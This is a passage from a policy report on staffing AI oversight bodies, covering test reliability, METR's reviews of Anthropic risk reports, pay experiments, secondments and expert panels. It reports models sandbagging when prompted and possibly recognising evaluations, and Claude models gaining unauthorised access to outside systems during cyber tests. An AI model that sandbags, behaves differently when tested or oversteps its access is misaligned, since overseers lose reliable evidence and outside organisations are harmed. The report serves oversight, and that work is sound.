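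*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a wide disagreement about AI to how easy it is to check solutions. Wentworth's best guess is that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks checking is generally easy in some sense, which would make delegation workable in some deep and general way. Public oversight is a kind of delegation, since governments leave companies to build models and try to check the results. An overseer can ask whether each task involves looking for a flaw or certifying that none exists, without settling whether checking is easy in general.

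Capability tests often involve the harder kind of claim, and they can give wrong results even when no one hides anything. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and break a job into steps. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, AISI found that agents with the best scaffolds reliably beat the best models with minimal scaffolds. The gap was widest in late 2024, when good scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. Even the newest and strongest models did not match the previous generation's best agent when given only a basic scaffold. A tester who used the basic scaffold could have concluded that a new model was weaker than a system people were already using.

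The gap was narrower in AISI's latest tests, but the institute could not tell whether that would last. It also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

The tester's skill limits how high a model scores, although a larger computing budget can raise scores too. Poor testing is hard to detect because it produces the same low score as a harmless model. If a lab's engineers underestimate how well a model writes software, customers will soon show them they were wrong. But when an overseer underestimates how well it plans a cyberattack, everyone involved welcomes the low score and has little reason to question it.

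Hidden aims are even harder to check for, because a model may recognise the test or sandbag. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers prompted them to, but it had not yet seen evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

The argument that checking a model is easier than building it therefore does little to reduce the illustrative unit's need for five test engineers and three alignment researchers. They fill eight of the unit's 13 posts for which a lab is the main rival employer.

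### How much a clean run of tests can establish

Even excellent testers can't turn a series of good results into proof. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and a team runs n independent trials, so that one result has no influence on the next. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

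(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such runs would be clean.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
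|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The top row uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials. Ten trials is realistic, since AISI repeated each task ten times per model unless it noted otherwise. A model that fails a dangerous task in all ten trials might still succeed about one time in four. Results from many similar tasks reduce this uncertainty, but not for a task that differs from the others.

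Public use offers far more trials than any test team could run. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of weeks of public use without major incidents. This evidence is useful, but it includes only the failures that somebody notices. If people notice a share d of all failures, the bound becomes 3/(nd). If they notice one failure in 1,000, a million uses give the same bound as 1,000 fully observed trials, which is 0.3 per cent.

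The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and in tests of AI models they often aren't. A set of 300 prompts may be 30 scenarios, each worded ten ways. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. If all ten wordings always give the same result, the trials count as only 30, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

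No adjustment can make up for a problem that every test in a set misses. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then passing any number of tests it recognises doesn't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

Real failures can cluster just as tightly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. Anyone who had sampled thousands of transcripts from other partners' tests would have found none of these incidents, and the 3/n rule would have given a reassuringly low upper bound on their rate.

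Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. The company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three, but it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

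A lack of expertise or money probably doesn't explain the miss, since Anthropic had plenty of both. Its staff had looked in the wrong place, and they found the gap because they were preparing evidence for an outsider. An overseer can apparently improve a lab's own checking just by asking for the records.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports explain why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed several of these reports in 2026, with different levels of access.

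METR's simplest success came from reading an argument closely. In May 2026, it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risks of models automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR could see that the argument fell short without finding out how large the risk was, so this kind of checking is easier than building a model.

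In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) took on a harder question in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

As part of its case, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, each of which it rates only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training it used, and its alignment tests.

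Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose four checks would each miss a hidden aim one time in three. If their errors are independent, all four will miss it about one time in 81. If they all fail for the same reason, all four will miss it one time in three. A reviewer needs to understand how training can go wrong to judge which case is closer to the truth.

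The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

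Access clearly made a difference, since equally skilled readers who saw only the public version would have rated the monitoring more highly. Limited access and time also constrained the review, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. Pay probably doesn't explain what they couldn't confirm, because METR's technical salaries overlap with those at the labs' European offices, and better-paid reviewers would have had the same document.

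Their reason for agreeing matters for the future. Testers can check limited capability more easily than good intentions, because they can set a task and watch the model fail, provided their elicitation is good. METR's June 2026 progress report combines eight open-ended challenge tasks with public information about how AI performs in the real world and what it has noticeably not done. METR says this breadth and deeper access let it put a limit on the risk without its earlier caveats. Some of that access came through the pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. As models become more capable, limited capability will offer less reassurance, and reviewers will have to depend more on evidence about what the models are trying to do.

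In November METR published a review based on much better access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The October and November reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of access. Still, the November review shows that a small outside organisation can reach a more worrying conclusion than the lab on a specific and important point.

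Better access did not make the evidence clear. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where it mattered most. Cotra had argued in September that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent only if the evaluators publish the evidence they relied on.

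Higher pay at METR would probably not have resolved the ambiguity. Anthropic's researchers, who earned lab salaries and had the company's data, were also significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant.

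## Deciding how much to pay, and whom

In the illustrative 40-person unit, a lab is the main rival employer for 13 posts. Higher pay for those posts could attract more and better applicants, keep recruits longer, and make examiners feel less need to please a lab they hope to join. But policymakers often argue that public pay should stay low to deter people who don't care about the work. The best evidence on these effects comes from field experiments on much lower-status public jobs.

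### What better offers bought in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda

In 2011 Mexico's federal government was recruiting 350 community development agents for some of its poorest municipalities. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied the effect of randomly assigning the wages offered. Sixty-five recruitment sites offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and 41 offered 3,750 pesos for the same job. Applicants took a three-hour exam that measured reasoning, personality and commitment to public service.

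The better-paid sites drew 26 per cent more applicants, though a difference that size could be due to chance. Pay had a clearer effect on who applied. Applicants at the better-paid sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job, and roughly twice as many per site had previously earned over 5,500 pesos. They also did better on the reasoning test and scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service, although fewer had done charity work in the past year.

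Recruiters then drew names at random from the eligible applicants. At the lower wage, 42.9 per cent of those selected took the job, compared with about 58 per cent at the higher wage. Few people refused outright at either wage. Most of the gap came from candidates the recruiters could no longer reach three or four weeks after the exam, some of whom had probably found other work.

Raising pay by a third brings in about 71 per cent more recruits, because 26 per cent more people apply and the acceptance rate is 35 per cent higher. But the extra recruits cost more than their wages, because the employer also pays the higher rate to people who would have come for less. If 3,750 pesos a month brings in 100 recruits and 5,000 brings in 171, the monthly wage bill rises from 375,000 to 855,000 pesos, so each of the extra 71 costs about 6,800. An employer that can raise pay only for the posts it struggles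 to fill avoids much of this expense.

The Mexican result probably overstates how much a similar pay rise would help an AI overseer. Only 14 per cent of the applicants had a job, and the two wages fell on either side of their average previous pay. Nearly everyone an AI overseer wants already has a good job. Raising UK AISI's top salary by a third would bring it to about $261,000, still near the bottom of the labs' European range before equity.

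*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of career prospects rather than wages. Zambia's government was hiring community health workers in 48 districts for a new civil service post. Recruitment posters stressed promotion to better-paid medical jobs in some districts and service to the community in the others. Once hired, all the recruits got the same information about careers and trained together for a year. Later differences between the two groups' work therefore came mainly from who had applied.

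On average, the career posters attracted more talented but less public-spirited applicants, as officials had feared. But the most talented applicants were equally public-spirited whichever poster they had seen, and selection panels hired mostly from that group. The recruits from the career districts made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25 per cent lower.

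The explanation applies fairly well to AI. A talented person has good alternatives, so if she applies for a public job that pays less, she probably cares about the work. Better terms bring in some applicants who care less, but a panel that hires on ability will mostly choose people who still gave something up to come. This protection weakens as public pay approaches lab pay. At full parity, the panel can infer little about an applicant's motives from her decision to apply, and has to assess them some other way.

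*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment in Uganda with BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation that was recruiting women as part-time health promoters. Earnings in the job varied widely. Each woman received one of three leaflets, which advertised monthly earnings of up to 200,000 shillings (about $59), up to 30,000, or at least 7,000. Higher advertised earnings attracted 36 per cent more applicants.

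High advertised earnings also put off women who had volunteered in health before. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the high figure made women more likely to think the job put earning money ahead of improving health. Recruits who had seen the high figure performed worse and were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Roughly a third of them left, compared with a fifth of the women who had seen the lowest figure.

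This effect depends on applicants knowing so little about the job that they infer what it involves from the pay. An alignment researcher considering UK AISI can ask former colleagues who work there. The highest figure in Uganda was also nearly 29 times the lowest, a far bigger difference than any overseer is likely to advertise. The risk is more serious for a new body that few people have heard of, so it should describe its public purpose as prominently as its salaries.

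*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides on health workers, reports that financial incentives and community monitoring had clear effects but changes in recruitment had little effect, unlike in some other trials.

### Why motivated people accept less

Economists have two useful models of the choice between public and private work. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, consider a worker whose project can succeed or fail. Her effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs her e²/2. If the project succeeds, she gets a bonus b. If she shares the employer's mission, she also gets satisfaction that she values at θ. She keeps adding effort until a little more would cost her as much as it gains, which gives

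e = b + θ

Satisfaction therefore replaces money one for one. Suppose she has no good alternative and a success is worth π to the employer. The employer's best bonus is then (π − θ)/2, or zero if she values success more than the employer does. With π = 0.6 and θ = 0.2, the bonus is 0.2.

An AI specialist does have good alternatives. If her outside offer is worth u and her fixed basic pay is w, the employer has to offer

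b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

The square root is the bonus that a worker indifferent to the mission would need, and a motivated worker accepts θ less. If w is zero and the outside offer is worth 0.18, the indifferent worker needs 0.6 and the motivated one needs 0.4. The motivated worker's bonus has doubled from 0.2, though she cares about the work as much as before.

The discount in this model is a fixed sum, so it shrinks as a share of private pay when that pay rises. Someone willing to give up $150,000 a year for public work would give up half of a $300,000 package but only 15 per cent of a $1 million one. A mission that was enough to fill a post when labs paid $300,000 may not be enough when they pay $1 million.

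The discount also depends on the worker agreeing with her employer's aims. Besley and Ghatak expect a public body to become less productive when new political leaders change its mission, at least until staff who prefer the new mission replace those who don't. A government that turned its testing institute towards promoting national AI companies could lose its most committed examiners even if it cut no one's pay. Private firms can have missions too, and a safety researcher who thinks she will prevent more harm inside a lab may accept less money to work there.

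The other model comes from finance. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, try to explain why bank regulators tend to be less skilled than bankers. In their example, a high-skill worker earns $600,000 at a bank and a low-skill worker earns $300,000. Both would take a $150,000 pay cut to be regulators, because they like the work or expect it to help their careers. The regulator therefore has to pay three times as much for the high-skill worker ($450,000 rather than $150,000), who is only twice as productive.

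With $1.8 million, the regulator could hire either four high-skill workers, who do as much as eight low-skill ones, or 12 low-skill workers, who would get more done. Bond and Glode conclude that spending limited money on the most skilled people would make regulation less effective overall. A bigger budget would bring in more regulators, but they would still be less skilled than the bankers.

This is a good argument against paying everyone at an oversight body like a lab researcher, but it is much weaker for the few hardest jobs. Bond and Glode acknowledge in the full paper that their results require that workers of different skill can substitute for one another to some extent. Two competent compliance auditors can read twice as many safety frameworks as one, but two average reviewers of an alignment safety case may both miss a flaw that one excellent reviewer would see, and so might ten more.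 At the prices in the example, the expensive recruit is worth hiring wherever she is more than three times as useful as the cheap one.

Booms make the problem worse. In the model, rising bank profits draw the most capable workers out of regulation. Research by Seru and co-authors on the careers of American bank regulators, described by PBS, found a similar cycle in the number of people who move, with more regulators leaving for Wall Street in good times and more bankers returning to government in bad times. AI labs are in a boom, so an overseer should expect to lose good people and set money aside to keep them. It should also be ready to hire quickly if a lab starts cutting jobs.

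### Examiners who may want a lab job later

Regulatory work attracts people partly because it can raise their later earnings. In an extension of the model, Bond and Glode assume that young regulators learn skills that banks value, and the best of them move to banking in mid-career. A rule against such moves would make young regulators more expensive to hire. If $100,000 of a recruit's $150,000 discount came from her hope of a later lab job, banning that move would raise the salary she needed by about $100,000 a year, or $1.3 million a year for 13 posts.

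Higher pay should give examiners less reason to go easy on a future employer, because they would gain less by moving. None of the experiments tested this, though, and the prospect of a job at a firm may not always make examiners lenient. Bond and Glode cite evidence that about a third of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, left for the private sector, and that those who left were the relatively tough ones. Firms may want examiners who have shown they can find problems.

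That is somewhat reassuring about bias, but not about retention. If the labs hire the examiners who find the most problems, the overseer loses the people it most needs to keep. A pay rise after two or three years could therefore do more good than a higher starting salary, because by then the overseer knows which of its recruits are excellent.

### The people who took the pay cut

UK AISI is the best test of whether a sense of mission can make up for lower pay. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer. Perrigo writes in a 2024 TIME profile that she took a big pay cut and thought it worthwhile for the chance to shape how governments deal with AI systems. She argued that such decisions belong with a public-interest body outside the companies. Geoffrey Irving had made a similar move from DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Reuters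 in a 2024 story carried by Fox News that its technical experts were "seeking more than a high salary".

A recruiter can't tell from these cases how many leading researchers would turn down a higher offer, because the people in them all accepted lower pay. Ten senior recruits might be ten of the 12 people the institute approached, or ten of 500. Profiles rarely mention the people who said no. Even if the first ten willingly accepted lower pay, the next ten may want more, because the most committed candidates tend to join first.

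Hogarth also said that the institute benchmarks its salaries against industry, so it has never relied on mission alone. At the top advertised level, its technical allowance closes about two-thirds of the gap between the institute's base pay and the lowest salary at the labs' European offices. For someone with a $600,000 package, it closes only about a fifth of the gap. The allowance probably makes a difference to junior and mid-level researchers, but the most sought-after people still need another reason to join.

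Researchers care about the work as well as the pay. In a notice for its red team, the AI Security Institute offers early access to several unreleased models, plenty of computing power and opportunities to publish. The labs offer these too. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (September 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Bharat Chandar of Stanford explain why they stayed in academia, and observe that lab staff use models months ahead of the public ones. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human work. An overseer without access to comparable models would be asking recruits to give up knowledge as well as money.

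Their decision is further evidence that some people turn down the labs. But both men stayed in universities rather than joining a regulator, and neither does the kind of engineering job that overseers find hardest to fill. They also describe friends and colleagues leaving their universities for the labs.

There is little data on job refusals, but Italy's data protection agency offers one example. After temporarily banning ChatGPT in 2023, it tried to hire four AI experts. According to a Fox News story, a dozen candidates dropped out over issues including pay, and the agency did not get the people it wanted. Its mission was about as public-spirited as UK AISI's. The two bodies differ in their work, reputation and location as well as in pay, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a worthy purpose isn't enough by itself to attract experts.

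An oversight body can cheaply collect better evidence about what it needs to pay. It should record every offer it makes, how long the candidate waited, whether she accepted, and what she did instead if she declined. It should ask those who decline what salary would have changed their minds, and keep similar records on those who leave. It would learn more about its own pay from thirty answers by people it wanted to hire than from any experiment on health workers.

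### What higher pay would not fix at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the lowest technical pay in the earlier comparison, but pay is only one of several obstacles to its recruiting. Transformer reported in September 2025 that staff have to be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's AI specialists at any salary. Siddhi Pal of Interface called the pool of AI talent with European nationality "very small". UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles.

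The office was also under pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubted there was a formal rule and thought an implicit political desire was more likely. Either way, the pressure further shrinks the pool of candidates, and a higher salary won't help if the best three candidates for a post all come from a country that already has many people in the office.

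Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. In Mexico, after only three or four weeks, recruiters had lost touch with about a third of the people they had selected. The higher wage reduced those losses, so better pay might persuade some candidates to wait longer for a decision from Brussels, but deciding faster would help more people and cost less.

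Location is the obstacle that money can most plausibly overcome. Pal said that European specialists who stay in Europe often prefer London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona to Brussels. Dal Bó and colleagues assigned successful applicants to municipalities at random, so they could measure how distance affected acceptance. Among people the recruiters reached, about 80 per cent accepted a post within 100 kilometres of home at either wage. Beyond 200 kilometres, acceptance fell to 25 per cent at the lower wage but stayed around 80 per cent at the higher one.

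A relocation payment might therefore work for Brussels, as might a technical office in Paris or Amsterdam. But the Mexican applicants were mostly young people without jobs. A senior researcher with a partner, children at school and colleagues in London would probably want much more than a third extra to move.

British experience suggests that these obstacles matter a lot. Hogarth told Transformer that the government had freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could act like a start-up. UK AISI combines higher pay, faster hiring and looser nationality rules, so we can't tell from its success how much each contributed. Still, the Commission could shorten its hiring process without paying anyone more, and it should do that before concluding that its salaries are the whole problem.

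### The cost of matching the labs

Suppose an overseer employs 40 specialists at $150,000 each, around the middle of UK AISI's range for senior technical staff. Suppose also that a lab would give each of them a package worth $600,000, including shares. Full pay parity would then cost an extra

40 × ($600,000 − $150,000) = $18 million a year

That is almost twice CAISI's annual budget of $10 million, a little under a quarter of UK AISI's $80 million, and a third of the EU AI Office's $55 million in early funding. CAISI therefore cannot afford parity on its present budget. UK AISI could, though it would be expensive, and extending parity to its whole technical staff of over 100 would cost at least $45 million a year, more than half its budget.

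The $600,000 figure is an assumption, and the estimated cost depends heavily on it. The table also shows the cost of hiring fewer people and the cost of a $1 million package, which is realistic for some senior researchers.

| Who gets lab-level pay | Extra cost a year at $600,000 | Extra cost a year at $1 million | Extra staff at $150,000 for the cost in the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | $18 million | $34 million | 120 |
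| The 13 for whom a lab is the main rival | $5.9 million | $11.1 million | 39 |
| The 3 who need frontier training experience | $1.4 million | $2.6 million | 9 |

The top row overstates the cost for a unit like the illustrative one, which includes lawyers and investigators. Labs pay most people in those jobs far less than $600,000, and many of the unit's lawyers and investigators would never consider working for a lab. But full parity would be a poor use of money even for a body that could afford it, as the last column shows. The illustrative unit is short of testers, and with the same $18 million a year it could instead quadruple in size by hiring 120 more people at existing salaries, if it could find them.

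For ordinary technical work, matching private pay can be quite cheap. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security was recruiting 50 AI experts and advertised jobs for IT specialists at $143,000, which Fox News described as similar to private-sector pay. Matching pay at a few frontier labs is expensive, but most of an overseer's posts don't need it.

### Paying a few people much more

The labs can outbid any offer an overseer makes to a particular researcher. A single pay package of $100 million would exceed UK AISI's annual budget, and some packages are larger. An overseer that promised to match whatever the labs paid would have no control over its own spending.

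An overseer usually needs a few people, perhaps three, from a larger group who could do the job, rather than one particular person. Some of that group will accept less than a lab pays. If a good candidate would give up $150,000 of a $600,000 lab package to do public work, an offer of $450,000 is enough. Three such offers would cost $900,000 a year more than paying the same people $150,000 each. The lab could still raise its bid, but it would have to do so for everyone the overseer might approach.

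Some candidates may accept a much larger pay cut. Bond and Glode suggest that people who have grown rich in the private sector may end their careers in public service, because an extra dollar matters less to them. A researcher who has already made several million dollars at a lab can afford to work for £145,000. Former lab staff are therefore promising recruits, provided that they sell their lab shares, which are a conflict of interest.

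High pay for a few posts creates problems. A manager on $150,000 may have to supervise someone on $450,000, and other examiners will reasonably ask why their work is worth a third as much. Ordinary civil service grades also usually rule out such salaries. The EU's pay scales are rigid, according to Baneth, so the AI Office would probably need a special arrangement. Governments have made exceptions before. American bank supervisors, for example, have pay scales separate from those of the rest of the federal civil service.

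The illustrative unit should pay most staff at ordinary public rates and give the 13 contested posts an allowance like UK AISI's. For the three posts that need frontier training experience, the head of the unit should have authority to offer several hundred thousand dollars, but should use it only after a good candidate has refused a normal offer because of the money. If candidates refuse because they want to keep working on frontier models, or don't want to leave their current employer for good, a larger salary may not change their minds, but a part-time contract or a one-year secondment might.

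## Bringing in contractors, secondees and outside auditors

Borrowing experts avoids some of the obstacles to hiring them. A researcher who would never join the civil service may accept a three-month contract. A government whose pay grades rule out a $450,000 salary can often hire someone who earns that much through a company, because the grades don't apply to a supplier's staff. If enough expertise is available this way, an overseer could draw on frontier experts while employing few of them.

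| Source of expertise | Who pays | Speed | What the experts can see | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor that builds or runs tests | The overseer, or each side its own costs | 9 to 20 months in recent cases | Public models, plus any access the overseer obtains | The buyer can't tell a good test from a bad one |
| Secondee from a lab | The overseer pays a salary; lab stock may keep arriving | Months | Very little about the home lab or its rivals | Divided loyalty |
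| Part-time panel | The overseer, task by task | About a year to appoint | Lab documents, if the overseer agrees to request them | Too little time |
| Crisis reserve | The government, during call-up | Days, with advance vetting | Incident data, some of it classified | Employers need the same people |
| Private auditor or non-profit evaluator | The lab, donors or a common fund | Weeks to months | Whatever the lab agrees to show | Soft findings that protect income or access |

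### Contracts for tests and benchmarks

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI developers and governments, published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test, DualChem, as 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate. The best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

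CAISI and Scale worked under a cooperative research agreement, which allows a US agency to contribute staff and facilities but not to pay its partner. That suits a centre with such a small budget. CAISI chose the benchmark's subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in training. But the first benchmark appeared 20 months after the partners announced their agreement in February 2025.

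Someone at CAISSI still has to work out what the 67 per cent score means. A model can answer written questions well without being able to guide a novice through the practical steps that usually go wrong, so a chemist has to judge how far the score reflects real danger. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must do this analysis and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could easily build more such tests in any field the government cares about, though Scale has a commercial interest in supplying them. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025. None of this suggests that DualChem is biased, but it is a good reason for CAISSI to have staff who can check the questions and the scoring.

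The EU AI Office pays its contractors, and MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported a tender worth €9 million (about $10.6 million) on 2 May 2025. That would pay 40 specialists $150,000 a year each for a little under two years, though it also has to cover the contractors' overheads. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and broader social risks. For each of these, the contractor holds workshops with the office to work out how harm might happen and where to set thresholds, then builds tests that only the Commission can use.

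A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, won the first lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will also assess frontier models for the office. SecureBio (2026), a member that designs biological tests, announced the win on 3 February, nine months after the tender opened, which is no faster than slow hiring. Contracts are most useful for work that an overseer can specify well in advance and use repeatedly, such as a set of private tests. They are much less useful when an examiner finds something odd and needs a specialist within days, unless the office has already signed an agreement to have one on call.

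### Lab staff on loan

A secondee can explain how a lab currently trains and tests its models, which few contractors know first-hand. The largest recent experiment in borrowing technology staff is the US Tech Force, which places engineers in federal agencies for up to two years. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that about 500 people had joined by November. The scheme is mostly for people early in their careers, but the government also sought more than 100 managers from over 20 partner companies. *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) lists OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners.

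These managers can keep their company stock. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said so at the launch, which Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) covered. A legal doubt remained, because federal law bars outside employers from paying officials for their government work. Many technology workers receive stock units that vest, meaning that they become the employee's property in instalments. In March 2026 lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), concluded that existing units could generally go on vesting during government service. Their reasoning relied on several conditions:

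- The employee takes unpaid leave for one or two years but formally remains with the company.
- The company awarded the units earlier, as part of its normal pay, and vesting depends only on continued employment.
- The company makes any discretionary stock award before it decides whom to nominate.
- People on leave for government work get no better benefits than people on leave for comparable reasons.
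- The employee stays out of every matter that affects the home company.

The lawyers assumed the last condition was met and did not examine how an agency would enforce it. They also assumed a large, publicly traded employer and mid-level staff who don't make policy, and they deferred the question of start-up stock. OpenAI was still private then, so the opinion is less helpful for its employees than for Microsoft's.

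These terms could bring a secondee close to pay parity at little public cost. Suppose a researcher earns $600,000 a year at a lab, of which $400,000 is stock. On a public salary of $150,000, with her stock still vesting, she would receive $550,000 a year, of which the government would pay about 27 per cent. The rest would be stock in a company she might be expected to criticise. If she had $1 million of unvested stock and a damaging finding cut the share price by 5 per cent, she would lose $50,000, a third of her public salary.

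A secondee who updates a tax agency's software can stay out of her home company's affairs, but this is much harder at an oversight body. A secondee from OpenAI could not examine OpenAI's models, and any finding against Anthropic would help her employer. Any new compute threshold she worked on would affect both companies. Anthropic would also have good reason to refuse to show its internal records to a competitor's employee. She would be of little use as an examiner, though she could still teach the permanent staff or help build general testing tools.

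Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. Kupor has promised safeguards, which include keeping company staff away from purchasing decisions, according to Fortune (2026). An oversight body would need a stricter rule, because all of its work affects the labs' value.

*Bridging the Expertise Gap* (von Knebel) cites research finding that regulatory commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. A one-year secondment is all final year, so the same shift could affect a secondee's work from the start.

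Universities, non-profits and state laboratories are safer sources of secondees. The main US exchange scheme lets agencies share the cost of a secondee with such employers but excludes for-profit companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). The institute suggests that Congress consider opening the scheme to companies, with safeguards. That may be sensible for crisis work, but the exclusion is an advantage for routine examination of the labs.

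### Panels and reserves

The AI Act gives the EU AI Office a panel of 60 part-time scientific advisers. The European Commission opened the search on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and announced the appointments nearly a year later, on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models.

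The panel avoids two of the office's recruiting problems. Its members don't have to move to Brussels, and up to a fifth of them, or 12 people, can come from outside the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The office could not hire those people as staff. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought experts in almost every speciality the office needs, including testing that tries to draw out a model's full capabilities, biological risk, cyberattacks and measuring computing power.

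The panel's sixty experts have limited time, so comparing their number with the size of the office's safety unit overstates their capacity. If each gave ten working days a year, the panel would supply 600 days, or the work of about three full-time employees. For each task, the Commission may appoint a lead member, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) provides payment only for these roles, and only when the AI Office has requested the task. The members' most independent function is issuing formal alerts about dangerous models on their own initiative, but the regulation doesn't provide payment for preparing them.

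The panel's access to labs' information is also indirect. A rapporteur who wants information from a lab needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it. An alert needs a majority of the whole panel, at least 31 votes. These steps protect confidential information and stop one member from pursuing a grudge, but they also make it hard for the panel to investigate something the office would prefer to leave alone. The panel is good at helping a small staff decide what to ask, but is poorly placed to investigate for itself.

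The Institute for Law & AI proposes a US reserve corps of experts for times when the government suddenly needs many specialists. Members would train together and get security clearances in advance. The government would pay them when it called them up, and would protect their regular jobs as it does those of military reservists. Even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. A top-secret clearance can take more than a year, and non-citizens generally can't get one. The institute also suggests cheaper retainer contracts, under which experts agree in advance to be available at short notice.

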